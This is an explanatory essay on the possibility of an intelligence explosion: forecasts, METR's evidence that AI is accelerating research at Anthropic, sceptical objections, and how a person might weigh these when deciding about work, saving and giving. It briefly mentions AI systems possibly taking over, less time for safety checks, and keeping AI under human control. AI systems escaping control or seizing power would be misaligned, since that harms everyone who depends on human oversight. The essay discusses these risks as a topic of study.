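# How the possibility of an intelligence explosion should affect present priorities and motivation

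## What an intelligence explosion is and which choices it touches

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), which would begin once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Some writers call it the singularity. People in the industry more often speak of recursive self-improvement, though that term strictly refers to the mechanism, not the result. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time people discussed it more on internet forums and in popular books than in universities. It bears on practical decisions now because AI companies say that their own systems already do a good part of their research. Someone who expects an explosion within a few years has reasons to work, save and give differently from someone who expects none this century, though people disagree about how much differently.

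### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wanted one built soon, and his article opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

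Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences, and it is hard to tell from them where a doubter ought to push. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it so that one can. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

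1. People will build AI before long, unless some "defeater" prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, the step to AI++ will come soon after, again unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument's dates are much more cautious than those of most people who use it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. This condition matters to anyone deciding what to do, because the conclusion covers only what happens without defeaters and doesn't support the idea that nobody could intervene.

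Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should manage it faster. The second premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Machine learning looks extendible, since anyone with a learning algorithm that reaches the human level can refine the algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction does not look extendible, and Chalmers conceded that brain emulation by itself isn't either, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent.

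The third premise contains Good's own reasoning. It depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail is that the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total increase is only about 21% however many generations follow, which is too small to be an explosion.

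(Even the favourable case needs something more. At one generation a year, 49 generations take half a century, which few people would call an explosion. So the generations have to get shorter too, and Chalmers relied on faster hardware for that. In the cleanest version of the idea, a design cycle of two years shrinks to one year, then to six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. Physical limits would cut it off somewhere, though human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.)

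Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on "intelligence" being one measurable thing, which many people doubt. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a correlation between that capacity and something people care about, such as the ability to do science. This version seems more useful in 2026, partly because it describes what AI companies are trying to automate and partly because it leaves open which other capacities would improve. Machines that get very good at AI research will presumably get good at mathematics too, but it doesn't follow that they, or the societies that use them, will become wiser.

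### The loop, step by step

In a present-day AI company, progress comes from two inputs. One is computing power, for training models and for running experiments. The other is the labour of researchers, who think of improvements to the algorithms, write the code, run the tests and decide what to try next. The loop works on the labour:

1. The company trains a model that can do some of this work.
2. Researchers hand that part over to it, and find improvements faster than before.
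3. The next model therefore arrives sooner. It is more capable, and often cheaper to run at a given level of skill, so the company can afford more copies.
4. The new model takes over a larger share of the research, and the following one arrives sooner still.

Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each turn of the cycle leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

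These four steps don't guarantee acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the condition for it, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in engineering terms: each doubling of research effort must yield at least a doubling of software performance, and this must continue over many doublings. If the first generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, progress is brief and starts to slow immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse think measured returns in several areas of software are high enough to meet the condition, and they give acceleration roughly even odds, a figure that other forecasters dispute.

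### Explosions in intelligence, technology and industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish the rise of AI capability from its effects on the world, which people often conflate. The intelligence explosion is the rise in capability itself, and it happens inside computers. A technology explosion is a large and sustained increase in the pace of technological progress across fields such as materials, medicine and weapons, because AI systems do research that once required people. An industrial explosion is a rapid and sustained increase in the growth rate of the physical economy. It would start when robots and AI can replace nearly all skilled human labour, so that factories can build more factories without waiting for workers.

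Their best-known claim is that technology could advance as much in a decade as it did in the last hundred years. They argue that this could happen even if software never improves itself in an accelerating loop.

The rough calculation starts with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. Research effort from AI grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. At present this hardly matters, because AI systems cannot do most of what researchers do. Once they can, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

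Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take far more than ten times the research effort, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, which is nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold over ten years.

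That is an enormous margin, but thinking is probably not the only constraint on progress, since drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average by itself, and that with so much thinking available, people would choose scarce experiments very carefully. They then allow a further factor of ten for physical obstacles. Their reply is reasonable, but the factor of ten is an assumption, and someone who thinks the right allowance is a hundred thousand would not expect the century of progress they predict.

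The conservative scenario excludes self-improving software but still assumes much further progress in AI. Algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient every year for a decade, and the decade begins only when AI matches human researchers across nearly all their intellectual work. Anyone who grants these assumptions has to plan for very fast change, even if they reject the most dramatic story about AI.

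Fast change is itself a problem because people do not think or decide faster when their machines do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course of action.

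### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

The fullest figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) summarises the company's own report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that such numbers probably overstate the gain. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company still said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". So up to September nobody had reported a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

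That changed on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. Growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI probably explains most of it, perhaps 80%, but that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

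This is the best outside evidence so far, but it is weaker than the headlines suggest. It covers only one company, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of it on trust. The published benchmark measure also depends on choices in the analysis. It gives 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's own models, but 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

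Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger increase in research labour, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates an increase of about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The match is suggestive, but people are not good judges of their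 own productivity, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

This is not yet an intelligence explosion. People still direct the research, and a steady doubling of the pace is a faster version of ordinary progress. An explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. On this point, Mowshowitz also quotes METR, which saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months but was not confident that it had understood the bottlenecks.

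### Urgency, focus and motivation

Hannah, an invented person, has followed all this and wonders what to do about it. She is 36 and analyses data for a group of hospitals. She earns $80,000 a year, has $60,000 in savings outside her pension, and gives $4,000 a year to a charity that distributes malaria nets. She has a six-year-old son. She has been offered a place on a two-year master's course but has not yet accepted it.

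"Should I take the intelligence explosion seriously?" is too broad a question for her, because it combines at least three questions that can have quite different answers.

Urgency is about how soon she must act. If she expects the explosion in about three years, a two-year course uses up most of the time she has left to act before it. If she expects it in thirty years, the course may be the best preparation available.

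Focus is about what to act on. Hannah could be sure that an explosion is close and still not know whether to spend her $4,000 on keeping AI systems under human control, on stopping a small group from using them to seize power, or on another of the decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges. She could also conclude that the explosion is close but that nothing she could do would affect it, and so keep spending the money on nets.

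Motivation is about the concern she acts from, and the debate about it uses three terms from moral philosophy. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown, even if everybody survived it. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form the most important one. A *person-affecting view* says that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who exist now or will exist anyway, so it wrongs nobody if people who might have lived are never born.

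A longtermist who fears extinction is concerned mostly about the generations who would never live, while someone with a person-affecting view is concerned about Hannah, her son and some eight billion others. Both might tell her to move her donation, and as long as they agree, she has little practical reason to choose between their views. But if slowing AI down would make extinction a little less likely and also delay cures that people now alive are waiting for, the length of delay she should accept depends on why she cares about extinction.

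## Choosing a probability and a range of dates to act on

To answer the question about urgency, Hannah needs a credence (the probability she assigns to a claim) for each of several dates. Published forecasts range from early next year to never. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters predict different events under different conditions. It is worth correcting for those differences before averaging the forecasts.

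### Forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of 2050

The fastest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when the "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Their favourite method takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a factor of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a factor of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But nobody has measured today's factor well, and Kokotajlo thought it could be as low as about 1.04, which would delay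 the date by about two years, to spring 2030.

The group's forecasts changed sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is a higher bar than the coder, because a company would have to prefer relying on AI researchers alone to having the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also puts the probability of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

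The reason for the move is also a reason for caution. They interpret METR's figures as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and had no firm explanation for why the model had missed this. Their new methods also give different dates. The old model, refitted to METR's number, gives a median of February 2027, while a simple extrapolation of staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

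METR warned that its estimate could be too high or too low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate may exaggerate the real gain because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because the baseline years may have been unusually slow. But further automation could make the figure too low. Bot Mutiny adds that other choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. At 1.1 times, there would be almost no speedup to extrapolate.

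Other people read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but says that if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

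The slower dates come mostly from surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert's forecast has a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, give a median date of 2047. People often quote "2050" without mentioning that it assumes AGI will exist before 2100. Multiplying the expert figures by the 80% chance that it will gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

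The panel's event also requires much more than an AI that can do AI research. The system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the human. Strictly, the panel forecast whether most of its own members will agree that such a system exists, not whether it will exist. An intelligence explosion could begin well before all these conditions are met, although someone who expects one in 2027 would presumably also expect the panel's event before 2050.

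The wording of a question alone can change the forecast date by half a century. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the 50% date for the automation of every occupation at 2098. Nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year gap. The survey dates from December 2024, and few people from the leading companies took part.

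The institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and one of its near-term forecasts already looks too slow. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is a reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, though one benchmark isn't enough to determine by how many years.

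### Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis

The disagreement so far has been about when an intelligence explosion will happen, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will happen at all. (He separately questions how valuable it is to reduce existential risk.) In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he gives five objections to the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

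Thorstad first argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating for long, so anyone who predicts that it will needs strong evidence. He thinks Chalmers and others offered little, which was a fair complaint when he made it. METR's assessment now provides some evidence, but it covers about a year of faster progress at one company, and the hypothesis requires the acceleration to continue over many doublings.

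He then points out that good ideas get harder to find. His main example is computer chips, where doubling density at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This slows progress, and the question is whether the effect outweighs the growth in research effort. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed that question for METR in July 2026, in a note on a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

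Economists usually model the problem by assuming that the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort and β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. While people do the research, R grows slowly. Once the software does it, on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). So progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse stated the same condition in terms of doublings.

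Thorstad's own example suggests that the loop can be very strong even when ideas get harder to find. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same decades, which puts λ/β at around five. But chips improved through enormous spending on factories as well as through research, and AI software needs experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, effort rises only with the square root of A when the chips are fixed, and λ/β must exceed two instead of one. Nobody knows the ratio for AI software well enough to say whether it exceeds two.

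AI research, like every other production process, has bottlenecks, so when most steps speed up, the remaining slow ones limit the overall pace. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent on waiting that AI cannot shorten, even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster. People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that a tenfold speedup is enough to worry about, and that METR saw no major obstacles ahead. However, Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

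Thorstad's fourth objection is physical limits. Transistors can't shrink much below a few atoms, and power plants and chip factories take years to build. These limits matter more for how far an explosion could go than for whether one starts, since better software can run on existing chips.

The last objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvement. But whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In the AI Futures model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to a general capability index, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. Yet the AI Futures Project also finds that the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 of those points. To judge whether AI could keep speeding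 up its own development, we would need a measure of skill at AI research, and nobody has agreed on one.

Bottlenecks seem to be the strongest objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. They make a short burst of progress followed by a slowdown quite likely, and they are a reason to give some weight to a sceptic's estimate even if every forecast of automated research for 2027 comes true.

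### What interest rates are said to show

Some economists look to markets for a forecast less influenced by fashion, because investors have money at stake. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead soon, so either expectation raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the standard formula, the real rate is about ρ + γg, where ρ is impatience, including any yearly chance of death, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to someone as they get richer. Long-term real rates were low when the three economists first made the argument in 2023, so they concluded that investors did not consider transformative AI highly likely in the following decades.

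The strength of this argument depends on how high the "high probability" is. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that money will become worthless to them within ten years, through either abundance or death. In the simplest model, the price of a ten-year bond falls by 10%, which adds only about one percentage point to its yearly yield. A 50% chance adds about seven points. A seven-point rise would be hard to miss, but yields move by one point for many reasons, such as government borrowing. So low rates are strong evidence against investors sharing the AI Futures Project's view, but hardly any evidence against their seeing a 10% chance.

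Economists could dispute even whether expecting advanced AI raises or lowers interest rates. People who fear that AI will take their wages may save more, which pushes rates down. If only a small minority expect advanced AI, they may also be unable to move a market as large as government bonds, although Chow and his co-authors reply that they could profit by betting on higher rates before other investors come to share their view.

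Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tried a different test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, that means investors either lowered their growth expectations or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. But the test only measures changes in investors' beliefs. Yields could fall because an AI model was less impressive than traders expected, even if they still took transformative AI seriously.

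Markets therefore give Hannah a reason not to hand all her weight to the fastest forecasters, and not much more than that.

### Mixing three forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts was disagreement between experts and half was each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who relies on a favourite expert ignores the disagreement between experts. They can instead give each view a weight and average the probabilities for each date.

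Hannah takes three views of one event: AI systems do nearly all the work of improving AI, and progress keeps accelerating. For the fast view she reads "likely in 2027" as 60% by the end of that year and 85% by the end of 2030. Those numbers assume no slowdown, and she thinks there is a 25% chance of one that costs three years. So her 2027 figure falls to 0.75 × 60% = 45%, and her 2030 figure to 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 79%. For the panel she uses the institute's figures for 2039 and 2050, with AGI as a rough stand-in for her event, and guesses the earlier ones. The sceptic's numbers are her invention, and they are where she puts her doubt about whether the loop sustains itself. (If she also marked down the other two columns for that, she would count it twice.)

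The last three columns give the mixture for different weights on the fast view, the panel and the sceptic, in that order.

| By the end of | Fast | Panel | Sceptic | 15/50/35 | 40/40/20 | 70/25/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 45% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 18% | 32% |
| 2030 | 79% | 5% | 1% | 15% | 34% | 57% |
| 2039 | 94% | 20% | 3% | 25% | 46% | 71% |
| 2050 | 97% | 40% | 5% | 36% | 56% | 78% |

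Almost all of the near-term probability comes from the fast column. So in estimating the probability for the next four years, Hannah can mostly ignore the disagreement between the panel and the sceptic and focus on how much she trusts the fast forecasters.

The middle mixture has its median in the early 2040s, which is a bad date to plan for. The mixture puts a third of the probability before 2031 and only another 12 percentage points in the next nine years. Hardly anybody expects the early 2040s. The median falls there because the mixture averages two very different forecasts.

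Suppose the master's course is worth twice what it costs her, but worth nothing if the explosion comes before the end of 2030. Then she should take it if the chance of an explosion by then is below one half. That means taking it at 15% or 34% and declining at 57%. Her choice changes when her weight on the fast view passes about 60%, so the weights matter for this decision and thinking more about them could be useful.

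Other decisions are the same whichever mixture she uses. If she would redirect her donation at anything above a 5% chance by 2030, she should redirect it, because all three mixtures give a higher chance than that. If she would run down her pension only at a 90% chance by 2050, when she will be 60, she should keep it, because none of them gives a chance that high. It saves a lot of agonising to work out the threshold first and then check whether plausible weights give probabilities on both sides of it.

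### Predictable updating

In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a mistake that people can make even when they average carefully. A person can accept the arguments in the abstract and feel nothing, while knowing that the next startling demonstration will frighten them. If they expect to become more worried, they should already be more worried.

A person's credence in an intelligence explosion today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Hannah expects a clearer picture in two years, with a 25% chance that it moves her to 40% and a 75% chance that it moves her to zero. Then her credence today should be 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 0% = 10%. If she says 2%, at least one of her numbers is wrong. The same rule implies that someone at 10% should see at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching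 50%.

A forecaster's probability can change by a large amount, but the forecaster shouldn't be able to foresee the direction of the change. Mowshowitz claims that anyone who made a major update in response to METR's assessment had made an earlier mistake, since the companies had been saying much the same for months. This is right about people who ignored the companies, but it is too strong in general. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about once in every 25 cases, and the forecaster should update a lot when one does.

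A good forecaster's dates should therefore move both earlier and later over time, as the AI Futures Project's have. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the group had moved its date for autonomous coding later, to the early 2030s. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Impacts survey's pattern looks worse. Over four rounds, its 50% date for machines that outdo people at every task moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042, so a reader of the third round could have guessed the direction of the next change. Some of that movement may reflect new respondents, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* cautions that an average can shift because different people are answering.

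### Errors and which way they push

Planning for a single date would lead Hannah to drop work that is slow to produce results if she chose 2027, or to ignore the next four years if she chose 2050. Mowshowitz objects equally to plans that need more time than 2027 allows and to plans that fail and leave no fallback if nothing happens by then.

Deferring to one's circle can make an estimate too early or too late, depending on the circle. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October gathering of AI researchers, executives and activists in Berkeley where timelines felt "uncomfortably short" throughout. Someone who spends the weekend there will probably come home with dates that are too early, while Hannah's hospital colleagues, who never mention the subject, pull hers too late. Agreement within a circle is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and his co-authors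 call METR's report their biggest single source, and Mowshowitz was responding to it too, so anyone who treats their views as independent counts much of METR's evidence twice. Debate may not correct these errors, since forecasters have debated these questions at length without converging.

Never lowering the estimate after a missed forecast biases it upwards, and the error is easy to commit by moving the date back a year and keeping the same confidence. The table says what to do instead. With the 40/40/20 weights, Hannah gives 18% to an explosion by the end of 2027. If that year ends without one, her figure for 2030 should drop from 34% to (34 − 18)/(100 − 18), or about 19%, and her weight on the fast view from 40% to about 27%. (This also satisfies Carlsmith's rule: an 18% chance of going to certainty and an 82% chance of falling to 19% average out at 34%.)

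The opposite error is to conclude from a few famous misses that forecasts of fast progress are always hype. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses in five settled predictions, but it selects the most prominent ones. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted much too slow a pace, AI experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders slightly too fast. That supports moving the panel's dates earlier. It is weaker evidence about an explosion, because people can be good at extending a trend but bad at predicting when it will change.

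### Signs for revising the estimate

It is best to choose which signs to watch for beforehand, because almost any news can seem to confirm a view one already holds. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast by defining "powerful AI" and specifying what would have to happen first. The signs should also closely track how much AI is speeding up AI research. By one count that Second Thoughts quotes, AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted when revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level, so a reader could argue that progress was near the forecast or far behind it, depending on which number they chose.

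These observations should raise Hannah's estimate:

- The speed-up due to AI keeps growing through 2027, say from 1.7 to 3 times, and outside evaluators find the same at a second company.
- AI systems start choosing research directions and designing experiments well, with little correction from people.
- Progress spreads to work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the length of software tasks that models can handle at about 20 times METR's figure when the results are easy to verify, but at a half or a third of it on typical tasks inside AI companies.
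- AI companies' revenue keeps accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, has it growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. This is weaker evidence than the others, since customers may simply be catching up with what models could already do.

And these should lower it:

- AI takes over more and more of the research while the pace stays near twice the old rate. That is what a bottleneck would look like, and it should move weight to the sceptic.
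- The length of tasks that models can complete grows more slowly. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts this for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can't expand so fast.
- METR or others revise the acceleration down towards the 1.4 times that METR found across all developers.
- The end of 2027 passes quietly.

A deliberate pause moves the dates later but isn't evidence about whether the loop would work once development resumed, so it belongs on neither list.

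Outsiders will see most of these signs late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, four months before the public could read about it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the company's public August report understated the acceleration. So Hannah should allow now for some developments that have already happened but that she hasn't heard about. She can write down the credence she would hold after seeing each sign and how likely she thinks each sign is. If the average, weighted by those likelihoods, is well above her present figure, she can raise the figure today.

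## Whether the interests of people alive today are enough

Hannah can't work out how much she should give up because of a possible intelligence explosion from her credence in it alone. Many people who work on AI risk justify their work by the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Others say this argument is unnecessary, because an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, and that is bad enough to justify the work. If they are right, Hannah doesn't need to settle the philosophical question of how much future people matter.

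They seem to be right about what governments should spend, but they may well be wrong about where Hannah's next $4,000 would do the most good. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these two questions as one.

### Jones's model, term by term

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats extinction by AI the way economists treated Covid-19, as a risk of death that people would pay to avoid. He starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount per expected death avoided that governments use to judge safety measures. US agencies use about $10 million, which means that people will typically pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

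(Hannah couldn't pay $100,000 if she wanted to, and people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk won't necessarily pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times larger. Jones allows for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more.)

In his model, people spend a share *s* of their income on reducing the risk and consume the rest. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption, which gives:

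s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next two decades, which is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. So the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and *s* is nearly the same.

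In the full model, Jones assumes that the risk arrives after ten years, that money could eliminate at most half of it, and that a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. The increase from 1.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 at the optimum instead of 0.01. The other two terms fall. Spending brings the risk down to 0.67%, and remaining life is worth only about 103 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger comes and have less to spend in the meantime. Multiplying the three terms gives about 19%, which matches s/(1 − s) when *s* is 16%.

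None of this places any value on future generations. If Jones counts just one future generation, equal in size to the present population, the optimum rises to 29.5%.

Under some assumptions, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (one half), the number of years of spending (ten), and the amount people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the product is below one, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The product is 3 in the baseline, but it falls to 0.6 if spending is one-fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. When Jones drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the draws.

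### Ten years of payments

These figures come from Jones's March 2025 draft, and their units seem to be wrong. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, yet people in the same model would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all the risk that money can remove. In dollars, each person gives up about $88,000 of consumption over the decade for a reduction in risk worth at most $33,000.

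Jones appears to count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost in lost consumption. If he counted ten years of both, the number of years would cancel out of his test. The baseline would then score 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

This damages his conclusion less than it seems to, because the answer depends heavily on how effective the spending is. With the cost counted in full, spending becomes worthwhile once a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 80% of the removable risk. If it would eliminate 90%, the best share to spend is a little over 1% of GDP a year, and if it would eliminate 99%, the best share is about 2%. A year's GDP in the United States is roughly $28 trillion, which could plausibly eliminate most of the removable risk. But the case for spending then depends on a guess about effectiveness rather than on the 15.8%.

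In the abstract of his published chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones keeps the more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) writes in *Existential AI risk* that his basic message, that society should invest significantly, seems incontrovertible, but she notes that he never says who would do the spending. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as unable to say exactly what the right number is.

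### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

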